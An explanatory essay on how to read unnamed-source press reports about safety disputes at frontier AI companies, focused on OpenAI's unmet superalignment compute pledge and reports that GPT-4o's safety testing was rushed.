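# Press reports from unnamed insiders about safety disputes at frontier AI companies

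## How reporters use unnamed sources, and what AI companies publish themselves

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish a good deal about how they test those models for danger, but much less about their staff's arguments over safety, such as how long testers should have with a new model or how much computing power a safety team should receive. Much of what the public knows about these arguments comes from news stories with unnamed sources, people whose identities the reporter knows but does not publish.

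One of these stories appeared in The New York Times in November 2023, a few days after the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Cade Metz, Tripp Mickle and Mike Isaac reported that senior OpenAI leaders had discussed whether to remove a director, Helen Toner, from the board. They attributed this to "a person involved in the conversations". The software developer Simon Willison (2023) includes the sentence among nine passages in *Deciphering clues in a news article to understand how it was reported* that show how much readers can learn from an attribution. This one shows that the reporters relied on one person, who took part in the talks. Readers do not learn which side that person took, although nearly everyone involved in such a small dispute had a side.

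### The terms of attribution

Reporters and sources are supposed to agree on terms before they talk. *The Associated Press Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024) defines the usual ones. "On the record" means that reporters may use the information and quote the source by name. "Background" means that they may publish it under conditions negotiated with the source, usually by describing the source's position without giving a name. "Deep background" means that they may use the information but not attribute it to anyone. "Off the record" means that they may not publish it.

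AP lets its reporters try to confirm off-the-record information with other people. A 2004 newsroom memo, *Washington Post note on use of confidential sources*, barred the Post's reporters from using such information even as a lead. Experienced journalists disagree about phrases like "off the record" often enough that the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* recommends dropping them and spelling out the terms in plain language.

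Most of the insiders in stories about AI companies have spoken on background, in AP's sense. The few words that describe them are negotiated. In *How to Read a News Story About an Investigation*, Benjamin Wittes (2017) drew on a decade as a reporter to explain the coverage of the Trump-Russia inquiry, and noted that sources can make their help conditional on a particular description. The description has to be true, but it can still mislead. "Three sources familiar with the matter" has to mean three different people who are each familiar with it, but they need not have been in the room or even work for the organisation. Wittes advises reading such phrases "both literally and broadly", but only in reputable outlets, since others may follow no rules at all.

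Read broadly, "people familiar with the matter" at an AI company could be researchers, executives, former employees, investors, lawyers for any of them, or the company's press staff. The Post's memo allowed reporters to accept information on background from spokespeople they had called for guidance, but spokespeople who called reporters were supposed to speak on the record.

### One story, line by line

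The best attribution in the Times story is for a video call on which OpenAI executives confronted the remaining directors, hours after Altman's dismissal. The reporters cite "three people who were on the call", all of whom heard the exchange directly, and Willison assumes that their accounts matched.

Another passage relies on an email from Altman that the newspaper had "viewed". It reports that Altman had complained to colleagues that a research paper Toner co-wrote seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety work and praise that of its rival Anthropic. Willison infers that a source showed the reporters the email and that they probably looked for no further confirmation. They hardly needed any to report that Altman had complained. But whoever showed them the email chose which one to show, and one message is weak evidence about the rest of a dispute.

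"Familiar with" is a looser phrase. Two people "familiar with the board's deliberations" told the Times that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had sided with the board members who wanted Altman out. Willison is glad that there are two of them, because the whole story depends on this point. But he also says "familiar with" describes people well placed to have heard from those directly involved, so what they report may be hearsay. For example, the Times reported that Anna Brockman, the wife of OpenAI's president, had urged Sutskever to change his mind, and attributed this to "two people familiar with the exchange". Those two people could have been Anna Brockman and Sutskever themselves, or colleagues who heard about the conversation afterwards.

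The article later cites the same two people familiar with the board's deliberations for its report that the directors could not agree on any of four candidates for a seat. A reader who counts each attribution as a separate source will therefore count too many.

Three people told the Times that the researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic had first gone to the board to try to push Altman out. An Anthropic spokeswoman, Sally Aldous, said on the record that the founders had negotiated their exit "on mutually agreeable terms". Willison treats this as at least partial confirmation, which seems too generous. Aldous confirmed only that the founders negotiated their departure, and she neither affirmed nor denied that they had gone to the board first.

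### What newsrooms require

AP allows reporters to use an unnamed source only if the material is information, not opinion or speculation, and is vital to the report; the reporter has no other way to get it; and the source is reliable and in a position to have direct knowledge. A news manager must know who the source is and approve the use. AP normally wants more than one source, but in rare cases it accepts a single authoritative figure whose account is so detailed that nobody could doubt its accuracy. The story must explain why the person asked for anonymity and, where relevant, the person's motive for talking, and it may not describe the person simply as "a source".

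A Washington Post journalist told Margaret Sullivan (2017), in *A quick lesson on anonymous source usage*, that many readers think the newspaper doesn't know who its unnamed sources are either.

The New York Times tightened its rules on unnamed sources in March 2016, some months after it had to retreat from a report, based on such sources, about a criminal inquiry into Hillary Clinton's emails. Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, printed the memo in which the executive editor, Dean Baquet, announced the change. Anonymity was to be "a last resort". If the main news of a story rested entirely on unnamed people, one of three top editors had to approve it in a conversation about that story alone. Direct quotations from unnamed people were to become rare, and at least one editor had to know every source's identity. Baquet admitted that the paper had sometimes been too trusting of what such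 sources told it, and that "it has turned out to be wrong". If these rules still held in 2023, the OpenAI story would very probably have needed a top editor's approval, since nearly all of its new detail came from unnamed people.

The handbook of the news agency Reuters (2008) says that reporters should normally have two or three sources for information of this kind, and that sources become less reliable the further they are from the event. A lone unnamed source must be a policymaker or participant with first-hand knowledge, or an official representative speaking on background. The person who described the talks about removing Toner seems to meet that standard. In the agency's more recent guidance, *Standards & Values*, single-source stories remain exceptional and need special authorisation, and reporters must weigh a source's "track record, position and motive". The newer guidance also softens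 the handbook's statement that a named source is "always preferable" to an unnamed one, saying that this is true only "in most circumstances".

In a 2004 memo, The Washington Post said it preferred at least two sources and wanted them to be "independent of each other", though a relevant document could sometimes serve as the second. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a well-placed employee gets this sort of thing wrong one time in ten. If two such employees each witnessed the event, and nothing made them err together, both will be wrong about one time in a hundred. If instead two people learned of the event from the same employee, both will be wrong one time in ten. The reporter can then write "sources", but the story is no more reliable than it would be with one source. Independence matters a great deal in stories from inside companies, where a decision may reach most of the staff through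 one meeting or one manager's message. A reporter could speak to five people familiar with the matter and still have only one account of it.

NPR, the American public radio network, made this mistake in January 2011, when it reported that the congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords had died in a shooting in Tucson. She had survived. *Accuracy*, a chapter of NPR's ethics handbook, later explained what went wrong. The first sources were officials in the local sheriff's office. The supposed second source was a member of Congress in Washington who had heard that Giffords was dead. NPR's journalists did not establish whether any of these people had direct knowledge, or whether the first sources might all have relied on one person. According to MPR News' *More gaffes revealed in incorrect Giffords report* (2011), which drew on a column by NPR's ombudsman, NPR even trusted its two sources over word from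 Giffords's mother, who was outside the operating room.

The test distinguishes between similar-looking attributions in the Times story. Three people who were on a video call all witnessed it, though they may all have belonged to the same camp. When two people are described as familiar with an exchange, both, one, or neither may have witnessed it.

Newsrooms may not always follow their own rules. The Post's memo bars personal attacks by unnamed people, yet the journalism professor Adam Penenberg, in a letter that appeared in Poynter's *Romenesko Letters*, pointed to a piece in which the paper's ombudsman had used anonymous sourcing to partly discredit a reporter. The rules describe what a careful newsroom intends, and only studies of accuracy can show how often its reporting is right.

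The rules at least give readers some idea of why a source went unnamed. *Who said that?* (Ashford-Grooms, 2025) explains that NPR's editors ask whether the person faces consequences that could harm their life or livelihood. Fear of being fired is a standard case, and staff at AI companies have that fear too. Some who have left also signed exit contracts that penalized open criticism.

### What the companies publish

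The most detailed official documents are system cards, in which companies report how they tested a model and what risks they found. A system card usually comes out with the model or soon after. It includes results from tests of dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and describes the work of "red teams", people who try to provoke harmful behaviour. It also lists the safeguards the company added and some of the weaknesses that remain.

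Safety frameworks are more general. In a framework, a company commits in advance to a procedure that sets out which abilities it will test for, what level of ability counts as dangerous, and what safeguards it must have in place before it goes further. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies also announce safety teams, research results and policy changes in blog posts, and make statements to lawmakers in letters or testimony. Testimony deserves some extra weight, because a witness who knowingly lies to the United States Congress commits a crime.

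AI companies publish a lot of material, and on some technical questions it is far better evidence than anything an unnamed employee could offer a reporter, because anyone who understands a test's described method can criticize the result. But a system card typically includes a test's outcome and not the schedule staff had to follow in running it. A company may announce a safety team without giving its budget or later reporting what the team received. These documents also seldom include objections that managers heard and overruled.

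OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 is a partial exception on dates. In it, the company disclosed that it finished training the model in August 2022, about seven months before the release. Readers still cannot tell whether anyone on the staff asked for more time and was overruled.

Some of these omissions have legitimate reasons. Budgets are commercially sensitive, employees expect some privacy when they disagree with a manager, and overruling people is a normal part of making decisions. A gap in a system card therefore does not prove that the company has something to hide, but it does explain why reporters go to insiders. A company is publicly accountable for what it puts in a system card, but it also decides what to leave out. Unnamed employees can supply the missing information without answering for it in public. Reuters tells its staff that responsibility for such information rests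 with the agency and the reporter alone.

A reader who has both kinds of evidence can ask how the reporters sourced any story about a safety dispute. This includes how many people they relied on, how close those people were to the event, whether those people could have had the same informant, and whether any document supports their account.

When a company responds to a report, a denial of the central fact counts for more than a general statement that the company takes safety seriously, which is compatible with almost any allegation. "Declined to comment" means less than it seems to because, as Wittes warns, an institution can decline while people inside it are talking to the same reporter.

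A story's value also depends on what it added to the company's own publications at the time. If unnamed staff complain that testing felt rushed, readers learn something about morale. If the staff also say how many days testing lasted, the company can dispute the figure, and a later document or witness can show whether it was right.

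## Unnamed insiders on the computing power promised to OpenAI's superalignment team

OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and set up the superalignment team to do this research. In May 2024, half a dozen unnamed people told Fortune, an American business magazine, that the team never received anything close to that share (Jeremy Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous ...*). Their claim is harder to check than a claim about a specific figure should be, because the promised fifth could mean several different things, and the sources' claims contradict only some of them.

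### The promise

OpenAI announced the superalignment team on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wrote the announcement and led the team. The goal was to work out within four years how to align "superintelligence", which means getting AI vastly smarter than humans to do what people intend.

Sutskever and Leike stated the pledge twice. Near the top, they wrote that OpenAI was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Compute means computing power, mostly from specialised chips. Further down, they pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. They called the new team the company's "chief basic research bet" and said they expected many teams to contribute.

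In the longer version, the compute is for a problem that several groups, including the superalignment team, are working on, although the opening lines alone read as if it were for the team.

Leike explained the pledge in two interviews that summer. He told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that "secured to date" covered everything OpenAI already had access to or had ordered. Kahn later described the pledge as a share of OpenAI's "then-available" computing resources, which slightly understates it by leaving out what was on order. Leike first said that the 20% was for "this effort", then corrected himself by adding "or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". He said OpenAI had chosen 20% because it was large enough to show that the company was serious. If the share had been much larger, people could have doubted that OpenAI would manage it while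 still training leading models. He thought it was the largest single investment in alignment anyone had made. The team had about 20 members at the time.

The other interviewer, Rob Wiblin, head of research at the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, suggested that such a small team might have more compute per person than almost any other. Leike said this was the wrong way to think about it, because the compute was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". His researchers might develop a method, and another team good at running things at scale might then use most of the compute. One of Wiblin's listeners had pointed out that 20% of the compute secured so far could look small once the company had bought more. Leike replied that the fair comparison was with earlier investment in alignment, and that the 20% was far more than a threefold increase over that. He was "pretty confident"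 that the team could make a strong case for more compute if it used up its share and had a good plan for using more.

Most retellings soon left out the words "secured to date". Wiblin introduced the interview by saying that OpenAI would give over 20% of its computational resources to the project. Even Leike wrote only that "20% of compute is not a small amount", in a tweet that appears in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). The missing words matter because they limit the pledge to a fifth of what the company owned or had ordered in July 2023, rather than a fifth of a total that grows with every purchase.

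### What Leike wrote and what the insiders added

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, within days of each other. On 17 May Leike gave his reasons in a series of posts on X. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time". He thought that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wrote that over the past few months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", but he did not say how large the shortage was.

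OpenAI dissolved the team at about the same time. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said its research teams would take up the team's work and that this change had begun "weeks ago".

Leike's posts are strong evidence that the team was short of compute at least some of the time. He ran the team, would have made or approved its requests, and spoke under his own name. He had just fallen out with the people he was criticising, which gave him a motive to make things sound bad, but his use of "sometimes" was fairly restrained for someone with that aim.

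Fortune published Kahn's story four days later. It described how the shortage came about. OpenAI gives its teams regular compute budgets, which it reassesses every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers can request "flex" compute, which is extra capacity on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. Kahn's sources said that the superalignment team's regular budget was far below 20% and that the company's leaders routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. Others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati replied to Kahn. The team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper on experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said that the lack of compute had held back its more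 ambitious ideas.

OpenAI's own publications included none of this. Naming the two executives also made errors in the story riskier, since either could have publicly contradicted it.

Kahn described his sources only as "familiar with" the team's work or functioning, a phrase Willison warned can cover hearsay. He kept them anonymous because they told him they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity (company stock they had already earned), or both. Some of the six were therefore probably current OpenAI staff, and the rest had at least worked there long enough to earn stock.

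The fear of losing equity had a documented basis. OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company or even to acknowledge that the clause existed. OpenAI could take back the vested equity of anyone who broke it, and staff had heard that they would also lose their equity if they refused to sign. After the news site Vox reported these terms, Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was changing its paperwork.

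Six sources is a lot for a team that had about 25 members at the end, but they may not all be independent. A researcher whose request McGrew turned down knows about it first-hand. But working out the team's share of the company's compute would also require the company's total, including chips it had ordered, and few people would have had that number. If a manager once told the team what its share was, all six could have been repeating that manager's estimate. Even so, a rough idea of the total would be enough to tell that the share was far below 20%.

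Every research group at an AI company wants more chips than it can have, so leaders must turn some of them down. Kahn gave no figure for how often other teams' flex requests failed. Without that figure, the refusals show that the team went short, but not that leaders treated safety research worse than everything else.

### When the shortage began

Five of the sources told Kahn that the team's problems got worse after November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, with Sutskever voting in favor, and then reinstated him. Sutskever did not return to work after that. According to the sources, he was the only person on the team with enough political capital to win arguments about its compute. One source disagreed, saying the team had had these problems from the start.

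The dissenter was probably the sixth member of the half dozen, although Kahn does not say so. Both accounts could be true, since the team could have been short of computing power in July and even shorter by December. The five had also seen little of the earlier period. Only four and a half months passed between the announcement and the crisis, enough time for one or two quarterly budgets.

The timing bears on whether OpenAI ever meant to keep its promise. If the serious trouble started in November, the company's leaders may have intended to supply the compute and then lost interest once Sutskever was no longer there to press for it. If it started in July, they probably never budgeted for the promise. Leike's phrase "over the past few months" fits the majority's account better, but a later report about Murati, discussed below, fits the dissenter's.

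The disagreement also makes the sources somewhat more believable. If they had coordinated their story, they would probably have given the same dates. The source who disputed the others' chronology still confirmed that the team never got close to 20%.

### Three ways to read 20%

One of Kahn's sources said the team never received a clear method for calculating the 20%. The promise might have meant "20% each year for four years" or "5% a year for four years". It might also have meant 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of it in the fourth.

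These readings imply different amounts of computing per year. Let C be the amount of computing that all the chips secured by July 2023 could do in one year. If OpenAI set aside a fifth of those chips for the alignment effort for four years, the effort would get 20% of C every year. If OpenAI instead promised a total of 20% of C, spread evenly over the four years, the effort would get 5% of C a year. If most of that total came in the last year, the effort would get 1% or 2% of C in each of the first three years and 14% to 17% in the last.

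OpenAI kept buying chips after it made the promise. Split evenly, the promised compute came to 5% a year of what the company had secured at the time. If OpenAI's total then grew to 2.5 times that amount, the yearly share would be 2% of the new total, and if it grew to five times, 1%. OpenAI could therefore have fully kept an evenly split promise while the researchers received only 1% or 2% of the company's compute.

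| Reading of the pledge | Share of the company's total owed in the first year, if k = 1 | If k = 2.5 | If k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Even split | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| End-loaded | 1–2% | 0.4–0.8% | 0.2–0.4% |

Kahn's sources all confirmed that the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. If the compute was meant for the team, this contradicts the "each year" reading. It is consistent with an even split over four years, which would have given the team 5% a year, and with a schedule that left most of the compute for the later years. OpenAI disbanded the team after a little over ten months, when an even split would have provided only about 4% in total. The words "never delivered" in Fortune's headline are therefore stronger than the sources' claims support, unless readers assume that OpenAI meant 20% every year.

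Providing most of the compute near the end fits the team's own research plan, which was to build an AI system that could do alignment research and then run it on a huge scale. Leike told Filan that, to meet the four-year deadline, he would want that system to be mostly finished after three years. He told Wiblin that none of the team's current methods were ready to run at scale. A sensible manager might well have held back most of the compute until the methods were ready, but would also have told the team about the schedule. Kahn's source said nobody told them. The plan also doesn't explain why leaders routinely refused requests for much smaller amounts in the meantime.

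### The New Yorker's figure

Kahn's story contained no estimate of how much computing power the team received. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published one in April 2026, in a New Yorker article about Altman based on internal memos and interviews. In a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16* (2026), four people who had "worked on or closely with the team" put its resources at between one and two per cent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was "on the oldest cluster [large group of linked chips] with the worst chips".

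This attribution is better than Fortune's, because people who worked on the team or closely with it could see how much computing power it had. But some of the four sources may also have been among Kahn's six, so the two groups may total fewer than ten people.

The New Yorker's four sources gave the team's share of OpenAI's total compute, whereas Kahn's sources gave its share of C. For 1–2% of the total to equal the 5% of C that an even split called for, the total would have to be 2.5 to 5 times C. For it to equal 20% of C, the total would have to be 10 to 20 times C, which is very hard to believe because the team lasted less than a year. OpenAI has not published C, so it is uncertain whether the total reached even 2.5 times C in that time, but Leike's definition suggests that it did not. C included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, so the compute running in early 2024 may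 have been only a little more than C, or even less. If the total was about equal to C, the team got at most two-fifths of an even split. The New Yorker's figure therefore probably puts the team below an even split as well, though not clearly below an end-loaded schedule.

The old chips could make the shortfall larger than the percentage suggests. If the four people meant a share of the company's chips, and the team's chips were half as fast as the average (a made-up ratio), 2% of the chips would do about 1% of the company's computing. If they meant a share of computation, the estimate already allows for the chips' age.

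Farrow and Marantz also reported that the researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for profit-making work. Directly after that claim, they added in brackets, "OpenAI disputes this". The natural reading is that OpenAI disputed the hardware claim but not the 1–2% estimate. Its silence on the estimate does not confirm it, but a company already contesting one claim could easily have contested another. Summaries quickly lose these distinctions. The newsletter Tech Brew reported that the team got "around 1%–2% (on the oldest hardware)", without mentioning the four sources or the denial, and implied that all of the team's compute, rather than "most" of it, was on the oldest hardware.

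Leike told the New Yorker on the record that the promise was "a pretty effective retention tool", presumably because it persuaded safety researchers to stay. Farrow and Marantz also reported that when he complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, they do not say who told them about this exchange, though Leike is an obvious candidate. If Murati did say it, this is the most damaging evidence in the affair, because as chief technology officer she would have known better than almost anyone what the company could spare.

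The superalignment team existed, published research and had some compute, so Mowshowitz's heading for this passage, "Superalignment Was Always Fake", goes too far. The evidence fits better with leaders who promised an impressive amount of compute before anyone had worked out where the chips would come from.

### How OpenAI answered

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions and did not immediately respond to Quartz, which followed up the story. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had already replied to Leike's posts, thanking him and writing that OpenAI must keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". In Kahn's account, they described an approach that emphasized testing models in development much more than theoretical work to make future models safe. Such a change of priorities could explain why a team working on distant problems received less compute,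 but Kahn does not quote either of them on compute.

OpenAI gave its first direct answer after politicians asked about the commitment. On 22 July 2024, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024), including Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, sent Altman a list of questions and cited Fortune's story in a footnote. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. They wanted to know what steps it was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, what the actual percentage was.

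The senators paraphrased the pledge loosely, leaving out "secured to date" and writing "AI safety" where Sutskever and Leike had written about superintelligence alignment.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied for the company, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to US lawmakers' concerns* noted. OpenAI described the pledge as "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured", to be spent on AI safety over several years. It said it had always meant this for safety efforts across the company, not for one team, and was still upholding the commitment. Altman gave a similar account in a post of 1 August 2024, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next AI model*. "As we said last july", he wrote, OpenAI would devote at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

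OpenAI had a point about the team. Sutskever and Leike had written that they expected many teams to contribute, and Leike had told Wiblin in 2023 that the compute was not necessarily for his own team. Kahn, and Farrow and Marantz, described the pledge more narrowly. Kahn wrote of a commitment to provide the team with 20%, and Farrow and Marantz wrote that the team would get it.

But Sutskever and Leike had reserved the promised compute for superintelligence alignment, not for "safety efforts" in general. They described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. Leike told Filan in July 2023 that probably more than a hundred people were working on aligning the company's current products, several times as many as were on his team. If the compute for such work counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could get much closer to its target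 without running any more experiments on superintelligence alignment.

Altman's version also left out the July 2023 cut-off, which Kwon's letter kept, so read literally it promised more than the original: a fifth of all the company's computing power. Such loose wording may have lasted for years. ConductAtlas' *Superalignment Research Commitment*, an entry by a service that monitors companies' policies, records an OpenAI page in May 2026 that still said the company was "committing 20% of our compute" to the problem and still claimed it had a superalignment team. If the entry is accurate, most likely nobody had updated the page.

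In its answer to the senators about compute, OpenAI gave no current percentage, schedule or definition of safety work. It did not dispute the central fact in Fortune's story or say what share of its compute the team had received. It argued that it had never committed the compute to that team in particular.

### What the allocation records could settle

The superalignment team almost certainly received far less than 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Kahn's sources all said so, the New Yorker's estimate supports them, and OpenAI did not dispute it when replying to senators on the subject. The reports that the team was refused extra compute are nearly as well supported, since the people who made them were in a position to know and the executives they named did not contradict them. The New Yorker's figure of 1–2% is plausible but less certain, because its sources may have relied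 on the same informant for the company's total compute, and nobody has said which months the figure covers.

OpenAI did not give this team a fifth of its computing power, which is what most people thought it had promised. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the pledge as written, because the pledge sets no minimum for any single year and its four years run until July 2027.

Only OpenAI's internal records could clarify the matter much further. Purchase and rental contracts from mid-2023 would establish the value of C. Quarterly budgets up to May 2024 would show the team's true share and whether it dropped after the board crisis, which would settle the disagreement among Kahn's sources. A log of flex requests from every team would show whether leaders refused the superalignment team unusually often. A 2023 plan for supplying the 20% would be strong evidence against the remark attributed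 to Murati, while the absence of any such plan would make the remark much easier to believe.

OpenAI would also have to list which of its projects since May 2024 it counts as work on superintelligence alignment. Meanwhile, the pledged compute has been shrinking relative to the company's size. In a later letter to OpenAI, Senator Elizabeth Warren put the company's spending commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, for AI infrastructure far beyond what it had in 2023. If its total compute reached 50 times C by 2027 (again a made-up number), the entire 20% would be 0.4% of one year's computing. OpenAI could then easily supply all of it in the final year and publish the figures to prove it.

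## Unnamed insiders and an unnamed company representative on GPT-4o's safety testing

When Jan Leike resigned and complained in posts that safety had lost out to products, Altman and Brockman defended OpenAI by stressing its testing of models in development. OpenAI had released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, four days before Leike's posts. Over the next five months, The Washington Post, The Wall Street Journal and Fortune each reported, citing unnamed people, that the company had hurried the model's safety tests to meet its launch date. The evidence is better here than in the dispute over computing power, because an unnamed representative of the team that ran the tests gave the Post the company's side and agreed with the critics about the central fact.

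### What OpenAI published on launch day

GPT-4o takes in and produces text, images and sound within a single model. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), that it had evaluated the model under its Preparedness Framework and that no category scored above "medium" risk. It rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion and "low" for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for acting autonomously. More than 70 outside experts had also probed the model for risks. OpenAI at first released only text and image inputs with text outputs, and promised details about the other features in a system card.

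In the announcement, OpenAI said it had run tests "throughout the model training process", but not how long the testers had with the version the public would use. The scorecard is dated 8 May, five days before the launch.

### The critics and the company's representative

The Post published the first account of the testing in July 2024, and the Sun Journal, a newspaper in Maine, reprinted it. Three people "familiar with the matter" told the Post that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to speed through the new testing protocol to meet the May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. All three asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and testers fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees.

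The party, though memorable, is the weakest evidence in the story. According to the Post, employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and people with that expectation may book a party early without caring any less about the result. Many of them were dismayed because OpenAI had treated its much-advertised protocol as an afterthought.

The Post also quoted William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, who had spoken on a podcast under his own name about "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Saunders resigned in February, so he can support the claim of a wider pattern but not the claims about GPT-4o's final tests.

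For the company's side, the Post relied partly on a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also unnamed, which tests models for catastrophic risks. He said that the evaluations took place during a single week and that this was enough time, but he acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". In April he had realised that time would be short and had spoken to company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

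A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so that it could start work "the moment we have the model". It scheduled human evaluators in different cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, a board of advisers that reviews the risk scores, that time to analyse the results would be limited. The representative did not think the team had skimped on the tests. But he said the team had told itself afterwards, "Let's not do it again," and that OpenAI was rethinking its whole approach.

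The company representative's confirmation that testing took a single week is the strongest evidence in the affair. The three critics might have got the figure from one another or from one unhappy colleague, but the representative spoke for the team that did the testing and had reason to make the schedule sound longer. His opinion that a week was enough is weaker evidence, because he was judging his own team's work.

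The Post said the company representative wanted anonymity to discuss sensitive company information. That is a weaker reason than fear of retaliation, particularly if his employer had approved the interview, which the Post does not say. When an official speaks anonymously, his company gets a detailed defence that no named person has to answer for later.

The fallback plan helps OpenAI's case in one respect, because with a tested version in reserve, a bad result would not have forced the company to choose between cancelling the launch and releasing a dangerous model. But the plan also shows that OpenAI meant to launch something in May whatever the tests found. It could work only if testers could spot a problem within the week and the advisers had time to understand it.

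Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied on the record that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been "stressful for our teams". She said OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests to meet its voluntary commitments to the White House, and had held back some multimedia features at first to continue its safety work. It had committed to allowing more time in future. These statements are consistent with the report of a one-week test.

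### Nine days and a refused request

In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite concerns that the model had not been tested enough and was too risky to deploy, according to Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024). On 1 October, Fortune published a longer story, *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), which also covered complaints about a later model. The Fortune reporters' sources were current and former employees and people familiar with OpenAI's operations, all of whom feared breaking nondisclosure clauses.

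One source called the launch "unusually chaotic even by OpenAI standards". Another said that teams had only nine days for safety assessments and had to work more than 20 hours a day. This source said safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them, over the commercial teams' objections, but this time she said the date could not change.

Sources told Fortune that OpenAI scheduled its announcement for 13 May to take attention away from Google's developer conference, Google I/O, which was due to begin the next day. OpenAI knew that Google planned to preview a model with similar abilities there.

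Kahn and colleagues acknowledged that the Journal had already reported "aspects of this timeline", without listing which, and wrote that they had independently confirmed them with multiple sources. In their story, the nine days, the long hours and the plea to Murati all come from one person. When Fortune (2024) repeated the nine-day figure three weeks later, it credited "sources familiar with the situation". The plural may reflect confirmation by multiple sources or just loose wording. The Post, the Journal and Fortune could also have interviewed some of the same people, so their reports may not be independent.

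The Post's one week and Fortune's nine days may describe the same period. GPT-4o came out on Monday 13 May, and the nine days before it, from Saturday 4 May to Sunday 12 May, contain one working week with a weekend at each end. No source gives these as the testing dates, and OpenAI dated its scorecard 8 May, which would be in the middle of the testing. If the tests had instead finished by 8 May, the company had several days left to check them.

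The claim about 20-hour days also calls for some caution. Nine such days add up to 180 hours, or four and a half ordinary working weeks, and very few people could keep that up. Some testers probably worked such hours on some days. If true, the claim would mean that the testers did more work than "nine days" suggests, but that some of them did it while exhausted.

### Why a "high" rating mattered

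Fortune's most serious claim was that OpenAI might have given GPT-4o the wrong risk rating. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published five months before the launch, contained the company's rules at the time. It rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. A model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category.

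OpenAI defined the persuasion levels by comparison with human persuaders. A "low" model could produce content about as persuasive as a low-quality article. A "medium" one could match typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with an ordinary person. A "high" model would be as effective as "a country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A "critical" one could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

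OpenAI could deploy a model only if it rated "medium" or below with safeguards, which the framework calls mitigations, in place. It could continue developing a model only if that rating was "high" or below. A "high" rating for persuasion with safeguards in place would therefore have barred GPT-4o's release, whatever its ratings in the other categories.

The rule still allowed OpenAI to release a model that scored "high" without safeguards if safeguards lowered its score to "medium", and OpenAI suggested that restricting access to trusted parties might be enough. But the GPT-4o scorecard rated persuasion "medium" both before and after safeguards, so the existing safeguards had not lowered the rating. If the true rating before safeguards had been "high", OpenAI would probably have needed new ones.

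The framework also covered models whose "high" rating emerged late. OpenAI promised that it would "not continue with deployment" of such a model until suitable safeguards were in place. Read literally, this promise applied to a model already in public use.

OpenAI used a "high" persuasion score as the framework's first worked example. In the example, the preparedness team reports the score, the Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence, and the company's leaders approve extra safeguards before the model is released. The leaders made the decisions and could do so without the advisory group, but the board could reverse their decisions.

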